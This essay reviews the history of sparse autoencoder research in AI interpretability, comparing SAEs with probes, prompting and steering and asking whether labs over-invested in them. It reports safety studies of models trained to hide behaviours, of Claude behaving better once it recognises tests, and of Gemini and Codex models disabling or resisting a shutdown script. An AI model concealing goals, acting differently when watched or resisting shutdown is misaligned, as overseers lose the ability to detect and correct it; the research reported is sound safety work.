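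Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly responsible. An automatic system had written the labels, often describing the tokens a latent responds to and missing more abstract meanings. In a separate test of detecting concepts, SAEs had an average AUROC of 0.695 with these labels and 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best latent. The higher score was only slightly above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counted words. Picking latents this way did not improve steering, where the score was 0.157.

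In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered the explanation that some latents mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly change what the model writes, and few do both. Strengthening a latent that responds to the word "primary" made the model end up repeating "school", while strengthening one that promotes words about hair produced a readable sentence about a girl's hair. To find latents that change the output, they strengthened each latent on a neutral prompt, measured how much more likely its associated words became, and discarded latents with low scores.

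The table gives steering scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, and the others from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

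Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to the score that Wu and colleagues reported. But their own SAEs beat that score before any filtering, and compared with those unfiltered results, the filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also makes the task easier by dropping the concepts that SAEs steer badly, so it doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of those concepts. In another of their experiments, a much looser threshold removed about 60% of latents.

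Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels by matching Gemma Scope latents to the tags that users had put on posts in online forums, keeping up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the earlier comparison, which used different concepts. But prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the earlier ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs.

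Prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen thought the comparison could seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, but recognised that it matters for most practical purposes. They described steering as controlled damage to the model and thought it more useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is correct. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) later reported better steering from combining latents that represent similar things. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead trained latents to predict those in the next layer, on the grounds that latents trained for reconstruction aren't necessarily useful for steering.

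### Finding mistakes in data

SAEs did better when researchers used them to look for problems that nobody had thought of. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues checked which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes.

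This made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also trained on the cleaned data. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would ever have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other people's datasets. One dataset is for classifying whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, and a latent that mostly responded to full stops had an AUROC of 0.82 on it. The texts from ChatGPT were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In this case the researchers did check whether they needed an SAE to find the fault. They ran their linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it was most active on punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without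 one.

They also examined CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it did not match the label were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote differed from the label on a quarter of them. The linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them.

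In all these cases, researchers first noticed the problem by using an SAE. When Kantamneni and colleagues later used a linear probe, they already knew what to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown problem. SAEs also separate a dataset's peculiarities into many latents that a person can read one by one, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix several of them. Because the faults are in the data, an SAE on a small open model can find them even if the dataset is meant for a much larger model. A researcher can therefore download a Gemma Scope SAE and do this for almost nothing. A laboratory that had to train its own SAE first would spend far less on a linear probe.

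Marks saw more promise in removing a known fault. In earlier work, he and others had used SAE latents to stop a classifier of people's biographies from relying on gender. They did not need labelled examples that separated gender from everything else, as most other methods would have. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the SAE method would work on harder ones. He still expected it to be useful for tasks where nobody can collect the right examples, such as distinguishing a model that gives its own answer from one that gives the answer its user wants to hear.

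### Searching for hidden behaviour

Finding hidden faults in a model is a more direct test of what interpretability could do for safety. In an auditing game that Marks and others published in 2025, investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. Smith and colleagues counted the game among the few encouraging results for SAEs.

The organisers did try a cheaper method, semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. It worked well for finding the problem in the model's training data. To Marks, this mainly suggested that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. A company can use semantic search on its own training data, but outside investigators usually can't because they don't have access to that data.

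Anthropic later returned to the same model with a newer method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. AI agents with this tool found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without the training data. The result supports interpretability, but not dictionaries. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the system that writes the descriptions is as large as the model under study, and the descriptions sometimes include plainly false details.

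*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) was a larger test. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and other institutions trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Among the researchers, Aidan Ewart had co-written the 2023 paper on SAEs in Pythia models, and Arthur Conmy had worked on Gemma Scope.

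The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation. The most helpful tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It had a second model write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. SAEs helped little, regardless of how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

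Sheshadri and colleagues used the SAEs in a fairly limited way. Their tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active latents at each token. A latent for a secret loyalty might not be active on any of those questions, and a skilled person would probably choose better questions. The agent also made poor use of several other tools that had looked promising on their own, so the result partly reflects how well the agent used its tools. But the same agent had an equal opportunity to use the other tools, and simpler tools did better than the SAEs.

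### Examining models before release

Anthropic has nevertheless kept interpretability in its pre-release checks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its safety report for a model released in 2025, has a long section on this work. Researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training. They also suppressed those connected with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, to see how its behaviour changed, and they used probes to detect evaluation awareness.

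A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading what it writes, the simplest check, may not reveal that it has. In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for this awareness in Claude. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* reported signs of it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. On the test transcripts, the method found these signs even when the model almost never mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't confirm these figures directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. But the signs became less common when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, as one would expect if the method works.

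Anthropic also used SAEs in these checks in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers estimated which latents had influenced the model's output to investigate what the model was representing when it did something worrying.

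Anthropic had this use in mind when it built its dictionaries, but it's hard to judge how much they add. Researchers checking a model before release try whatever might turn up a problem, and have little reason to compare methods. Their use of SAEs shows that they consider them worth having, but this is weaker evidence than a result showing that SAEs beat a linear probe or a careful reading of the transcripts. Anthropic had also already built the systems for training SAEs, so one more costs it much less than it would cost a laboratory starting from nothing.

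## Did concentrating on one method narrow the research?

A laboratory that already has the systems for training SAEs can train another with little extra work, which gives it a reason to keep using them even when another method might work better. By 2025, some of the people who built Gemma Scope suspected that interpretability researchers had put too much of their effort into SAEs.

The answer depends partly on what counts as narrow. Outsiders can check what share of a team's people and publications goes to one method, and how quickly the team moves to another when the evidence changes. A team that works only on SAEs for a year and then changes method in response to new evidence is narrow by the first measure but not by the second.

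### How much of the work was dictionary learning?

Anthropic's team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, so its output is fairly easy to count. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's feed, lists the title, date and a one-line summary of each piece up to July 2026. Its entries for 2023 match Anthropic's own index.

The table counts standalone pieces. It leaves out the *Circuits Updates* bulletins, which collect small findings, and two pieces published on another Anthropic site in 2025. A piece counts as dictionary learning if its title or summary is about SAEs, related dictionaries such as transcoders, or the features learned with them. The two circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 also count, because their graphs depend on a CLT.

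| Year | Standalone pieces | On dictionary learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2025 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 2026, to 6 July | 4 | 0 | 0% |

In 2024, every standalone piece that reported results was about dictionary learning, and the only other piece was an essay on qualitative research. The yearly totals are so small that reclassifying one paper changes a year's share by 10 to 25 percentage points. For example, the 2025 paper on interference weights could reasonably count as dictionary learning, which would make that year seven out of ten. The zero for 2026 is also a little misleading, because the team's May and June bulletins were both about dictionary learning.

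The share of people working on SAEs is harder to estimate. In April 2024 Anthropic had separate groups for dictionary learning, attention and circuits, which suggests that much of the team was working on something else. But the Sonnet paper has 26 authors, probably including all 18 members of the team, so the other groups must have put at least some time into SAEs, even if each person did only a small task.

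For Google DeepMind, a rough equivalent is the list of forum posts by János Kramár, who co-wrote much of the team's work. Before April 2024, his posts covered two projects, one on how models recall facts and one on tracing a model's behaviour to its components, and neither was about SAEs. From then until March 2025, every post was about SAEs: a progress update, two new designs and the negative results on practical tasks. One person's posts may not represent the whole team, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team also recalled spending much of 2024 on SAEs.

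The sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 in June 2024 and a set of models with sparse weights in November 2025 are the two large projects that stand out at OpenAI, so a percentage would mean little there.

### The case that the field over-invested

In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that it had about a third of the full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, and scaling SAEs was a major priority there. That month, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Every item in its progress update was about SAEs except one on software tools. OpenAI was about to publish its own SAEs, so three well-resourced teams were pursuing the same method at once.

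When Smith and colleagues reported their negative results in March 2025, they speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They thought the large investment had made most sense while SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, the investment looked too large, even though SAEs still had uses. The right number of people working on SAEs could still be well above zero, but Smith and colleagues didn't estimate that number or how many people were working on them.

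Researchers had spent a lot of time trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and Smith and colleagues advised them to do much less of this. They preferred projects that took a known fault, worked out why it happened, changed the training to fix it and then checked that the fault had shrunk. Their example was Matryoshka SAEs, which reduced absorption. They also wanted SAEs that needed less compute, even at some loss of quality, since a researcher who no longer expects to find a model's true concepts has less need for the best possible dictionary.

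By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team was more critical of its own work, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. It had hoped that SAEs could turn any activation into something readable, but in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether they could. It found SAE designs with lower error, but couldn't say how low the error had to be or what new things a better SAE would let people do. Nanda (2025) said much the same about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

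This criticism is mainly about how the team measured progress. A team with everyone working on SAEs could still discover within months that linear probes do better at a practical task, if it ran the comparison. DeepMind's own probing test used about 9,000 prompts and mostly existing SAEs, so it was small compared with the project that had produced them. The team didn't think the test alone justified changing priorities, and its decision also rested on other groups' negative results and the known faults of SAEs. But concentration did make the poor measure more harmful, because OpenAI and DeepMind were both designing new SAEs and judging them largely by reconstruction and sparsity, so a weakness in that measure affected both teams.

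### Casper's objection

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, with a probability for each. He judged that the Sonnet paper, published on 21 May, had done three of the ten. It had found latents related to safety, for instance, but had not used them to find and remove a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with other methods.

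Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74. Since the paper did three things, this means:

3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

His probabilities added up to 3.74, so he had expected the paper to do between three and four things on the list. It did three, which is less than one item short. His argument about which items were missing is stronger. He called the experiments brilliant, but he thought Anthropic had relied on hand-picked examples and hadn't compared SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

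In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that the steering demonstrations were already a practical use. Casper replied that a better test would choose the changes in advance, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with those of existing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE takes so much compute before anyone can use it. Another reader argued that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models at all, and that independent researchers could run the other tests but not that one.

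Later work partly supported both of them. When Wu and colleagues compared steering methods in 2025, SAEs did far worse than prompting, the kind of result Casper had wanted someone to look for. But their comparison relied on dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which only a large laboratory had the resources to train.

Casper also began to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability research served the company's image more than safety. Missing comparisons are weak evidence for that, since researchers often test whether a method works at all before testing whether it is the best. Anthropic's October 2024 comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones was a step towards what Casper had asked for, although it came five months after the Sonnet paper.

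### The case for concentrating

Researchers needed a large run to answer some questions, such as whether dictionary learning would work on a commercial model at all. Even in its most critical account, Google DeepMind counted it as progress that nothing had broken when people scaled SAEs to the largest models.

The large runs also produced much of the evidence against SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope's dictionaries, and the main comparisons on probing and steering used them too. If the laboratories had spread their people over five methods in 2024, researchers might have had no dictionaries good enough to make a negative result convincing, because anyone could have blamed a small or badly trained SAE. But the laboratories could have run comparisons on small models first, and a poor result there might have made them more cautious about the large runs.

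Anthropic also kept other work going. In April 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn were setting up their small working group on model design because parts of the standard transformer make interpretation harder. One example is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and which Anthropic's team had spent years trying to get rid of. The team thought changing the model might save a lot of interpretability work later. This was an alternative to dictionary learning because it would alter the model instead of analysing it after training.

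The team also tested one of the assumptions behind SAEs. Jack Lindsey wanted to know whether a model uses the directions an SAE finds, or whether they only look meaningful to people. In a four-layer transformer, he switched latents off or doubled their strength, then compared the effect on the model's predictions with that of other changes of a similar size. Changing the latents worsened predictions more than he would have expected by chance. The results were preliminary, but the experiment suggests that the team was still questioning its method.

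Tom Henighan's comparison with caloric theory offers a more general defence. Besides helping Carnot, that theory explained most of the measurements available at the time and led to a correction of Newton's figure for the speed of sound that lasted nearly a century. This justifies working on an imperfect theory, but it doesn't show that most of a field should work on the same one. Henighan also thought that designing experiments to disprove such theories would be a central challenge.

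The same bulletin has an example of what a concentrated team may put off. Olah, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Jermyn pointed out that an SAE considers only the activations, and ignores what the model does with them. They suggested adding two terms to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + α‖f ⊙ g‖₁ + β|(x − x̂) · h|

f is the list of latent strengths, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of their sizes. The gradient g measures how a small change in each latent would change the language model's own loss, and h measures the same for each activation. Multiplying each strength by its gradient (f ⊙ g) estimates how much that latent affects the model's predictions, so the third term favours dictionaries in which only a few latents matter on each token. The last term penalises the SAE for leaving out anything that affects the predictions.

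The four researchers tried this briefly on a one-layer model, where the latents seemed about as good as usual. They planned to return to it, though perhaps not for a few months, and invited others to try it. It might never have worked, but it addressed one of the method's main weaknesses, and the team was busy at the time with much larger runs of the ordinary kind. In a May 2026 bulletin, Anthropic reported on a related question, finding that a latent's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

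The last defence is that Anthropic tended to build infrastructure only after an idea had shown some success, so the team didn't commit to years of SAE work before it had any results. But this also meant that the first method to succeed got the good infrastructure, and later ideas had to compete with a method that was already fast and convenient to use.

Marks also questioned the over-investment argument. He thought some of the negative results counted against interpretability in general, and if he was right, moving people from SAEs to another interpretability method wouldn't have helped much. He also thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. This defends SAEs as they are, but it makes the largest dictionaries harder to justify, since their main advantage is that they are more complete.

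Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, described SAEs as the field's biggest bet and reported that they hadn't lived up to initial expectations. Nanda had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium-sized one. Someone with his earlier view could reasonably have put a lot of people on SAEs in 2023 while expecting them to fail, so the disappointing results don't show that the decision was a mistake. It is harder to defend how long the laboratories waited to find out whether SAEs worked.

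### What Google DeepMind did next

Each team's work after 2024 is a test of whether it was stuck on one method. DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024 and announced less than eight months later that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. It planned to study how further training changes a model, as well as models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

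In December 2025 the team described a broader change. It had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer a network, and would instead work on problems it thought mattered for making advanced AI safe. The team wanted each project to have a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. It said researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading what the model writes, and use complicated ones only if those failed. They could still follow their curiosity, but should aim to check after about two weeks whether it was leading anywhere.

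Google DeepMind's main example came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team compared its activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. It then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

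v = x(test) − x(real user)

x′ = x − sv

The number s sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases when this direction was suppressed. Some of that misbehaviour might have occurred because the direction was related to misalignment as well as to testing, but Google DeepMind thought this unlikely. SAEs did no better than this very simple method, although DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such steering easier.

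Another project studied a model's written reasoning instead of its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that the computer would shut it down if it requested the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script first. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, a separate group, later found that some Codex models still resisted occasionally, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

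Most of the people who made these changes had also built the dictionaries. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists eight authors for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and five of them had worked on the first Gemma Scope. A sixth, Callum McDougall, led most of Gemma Scope 2. This is good evidence that working on SAEs didn't stop them from moving to other methods.

Yet Gemma Scope 2 came out the same month. The team may have seen it as a service to other researchers, or may simply have been finishing what it had started, and it already had most of the code. There was mild lock-in, because having the tools made it easy to keep producing dictionaries, but most of the team's new ideas were about other methods.

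One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Google DeepMind accepted that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it thought most interpretability researchers were already drawn to such work, so one more person would probably do more good on a practical problem.

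*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objected to judging research by its results on a chosen task. The objection has merit, because a team can fit its methods to one task just as it can to reconstruction error. Google DeepMind itself gave the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model writes "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a test and miss every more careful lie. The team's answer was to keep looking for ways a task could mislead, and to replace the task when it did. That seems better than having no test, but it relies on the researchers noticing the problem.

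### How OpenAI and Anthropic moved

OpenAI changed its approach more completely. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training language models whose internal steps are simpler and easier to trace. In an ordinary model, a neuron connects to a huge number of others. OpenAI's researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them.

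Like dictionary learning, this newer method depends on sparsity, but it changes the language model itself before anyone tries to interpret it. Anthropic had tried to build models with readable neurons before turning to SAEs, but it limited how many neurons could be active rather than how many connections they had.

In its post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI calls the research a very ambitious bet and presents it as a complement to analysing ordinary models. The main doubt is cost, as Google DeepMind saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. If they don't, researchers will still need a way to interpret ordinary models.

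Leo Gao, who had built most of OpenAI's SAE system, also worked on the sparse models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after DeepMind's announcement, he defended the goal of understanding networks completely and offered the sparse circuits as evidence of progress. He was giving his own opinion, not his team's, but it shows that a researcher could leave SAEs without giving up on full understanding. Gao changed methods because he still wanted a complete explanation, while DeepMind's team had stopped expecting one.

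Anthropic kept its old method while adding others. In July 2025 it used pairs of features to explain attention, the biggest gap in its attribution graphs four months earlier. In August it published a small study of how transcoders can misrepresent a model. In 2026 it published work on emotion concepts, a tool for examining attention heads, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

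The clearest departure is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 6 July 2026). The researchers found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate thought.

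They found these representations with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If x is a list of activations and y is what the model goes on to produce, each entry is:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens averages the effect of activations on the eventual output over many contexts, which reveals the concepts the model is ready to put into words. Such a calculation uses the model's own derivatives, so it doesn't require training a dictionary first. It also accounts for how activations affect the output, something the 2024 proposal had tried to add to SAEs.

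Liang's (2026) seminar slides on the paper list its 16 authors. Seven had worked on the March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, and only four on the Sonnet paper. Among the others is Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study that tested SAE probes on 113 datasets and found they rarely helped. Much of the new work at Anthropic therefore came from people who hadn't built the 2024 dictionaries, whereas at DeepMind most of the builders changed direction themselves.

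Some of the same people continued to work on dictionaries. Ben Thompson, one of the 16, also worked on the turn-averaged SAEs in Anthropic's June 2026 bulletin, and Isaac Kauvar, another of the 16, co-wrote the May study of which latents steer behaviour. Anthropic was probably not locked into SAEs, since its main papers of 2026 didn't use them, but it probably hadn't decided they were a mistake either, since its researchers kept improving them.

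These publication dates don't show exactly when a team changed its mind. OpenAI's sparse models came out 17 months after its SAEs, but work on them must have started well before they were released. The dates are most useful for DeepMind, because it announced its decision separately from the research that followed.

### What the teams could take with them

The tools for reading and altering activations were the most reusable part of the engineering. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that its software for this wasn't specific to SAEs. Linear probes need recorded activations, and steering needs a way to change them while the model runs, so a team that could do both for SAEs could try these simpler methods right away.

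The systems for training dictionaries are more specialised. Anthropic reused its system's design for CLTs, and Google DeepMind used its own system for Gemma Scope 2, but calculating a direction from two prompts doesn't require 100 terabytes of shuffled data. Finished dictionaries remain somewhat useful even when nobody is training new ones. Google DeepMind advised researchers who already had CLTs and could easily draw attribution graphs to treat them as a standard tool.

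Much of what the researchers had learned was also useful in other work, including how to form several explanations of a model's behaviour, design experiments to distinguish them, and avoid accepting the first plausible one. Google DeepMind found that these habits mattered as much when researchers changed the wording of a prompt as when they changed an activation. In a project its team supervised, two researchers studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They let an ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when the ordinary model should go back and reconsider. They then used a steering vector to make it do so. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

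Features also helped with older questions. In July 2025, Olah returned to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper on how transformers move information. Anthropic's bulletin explains that the team had no way to extract features from a model when it wrote that paper, but now it did. In January, Neuronpedia (2026) announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covering circuit tracing, Gemma Scope 2 and a newer project on the character that an AI assistant adopts. Anthropic's researchers had studied that character by looking for the directions along which activations vary most, a much older technique than SAEs.

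### Was team structure to blame?

Something the research groups had in common explains their choice of SAEs better than the structure of any one team does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI divided the work quite differently but all chose SAEs within about a year. Cunningham and colleagues, who had no laboratory behind them, also chose SAEs, as did the group in Shanghai. Large engineering teams could still narrow research if people felt obliged to use what the teams had built.

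The most obvious explanation for the concentration on one method is that researchers read the same papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* offered a promising result and a clear next step, and researchers could show progress by improving a metric. One commenter on DeepMind's change of direction, a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed a culture that deferred too much to admired researchers such as Olah, and thought the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable. Deference may have played a part, but the early results were also good enough to interest people with no particular loyalty to Anthropic, so the method's popularity alone doesn't show that researchers were choosing badly.

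Leadership and company priorities seem to explain more of what happened afterwards. OpenAI disbanded the team that included its interpretability group in May 2024, so its later choices followed a reorganisation as well as a scientific result. At Anthropic, researchers had to examine new models before release, which favours methods that work quickly on unstudied models. Lindsey's team of five was well placed to explore because it was among the first to study the internals of each new model and had access to private training records. Google DeepMind denied that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and said its team had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't easily check that, but several researchers outside the companies had already argued for the same approach.

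Team structure may still have affected how each laboratory's research changed. A small team with one lead can change direction with a single decision, as DeepMind's did, while a larger team with several groups can add a method and keep the old one, as Anthropic's did. This is only a guess, because there are just three laboratories and they differ in many other ways.

The newer approach, pragmatic interpretability, has also become popular. The *Shallow Review* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working on it full-time in 2025. In April 2024, Anthropic had estimated that there were about 50 positions in all of mechanistic interpretability. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the later one covers a loosely defined area, but they suggest that about as many people now work on the pragmatic approach alone as worked in the entire field when the laboratories were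 scaling SAEs.
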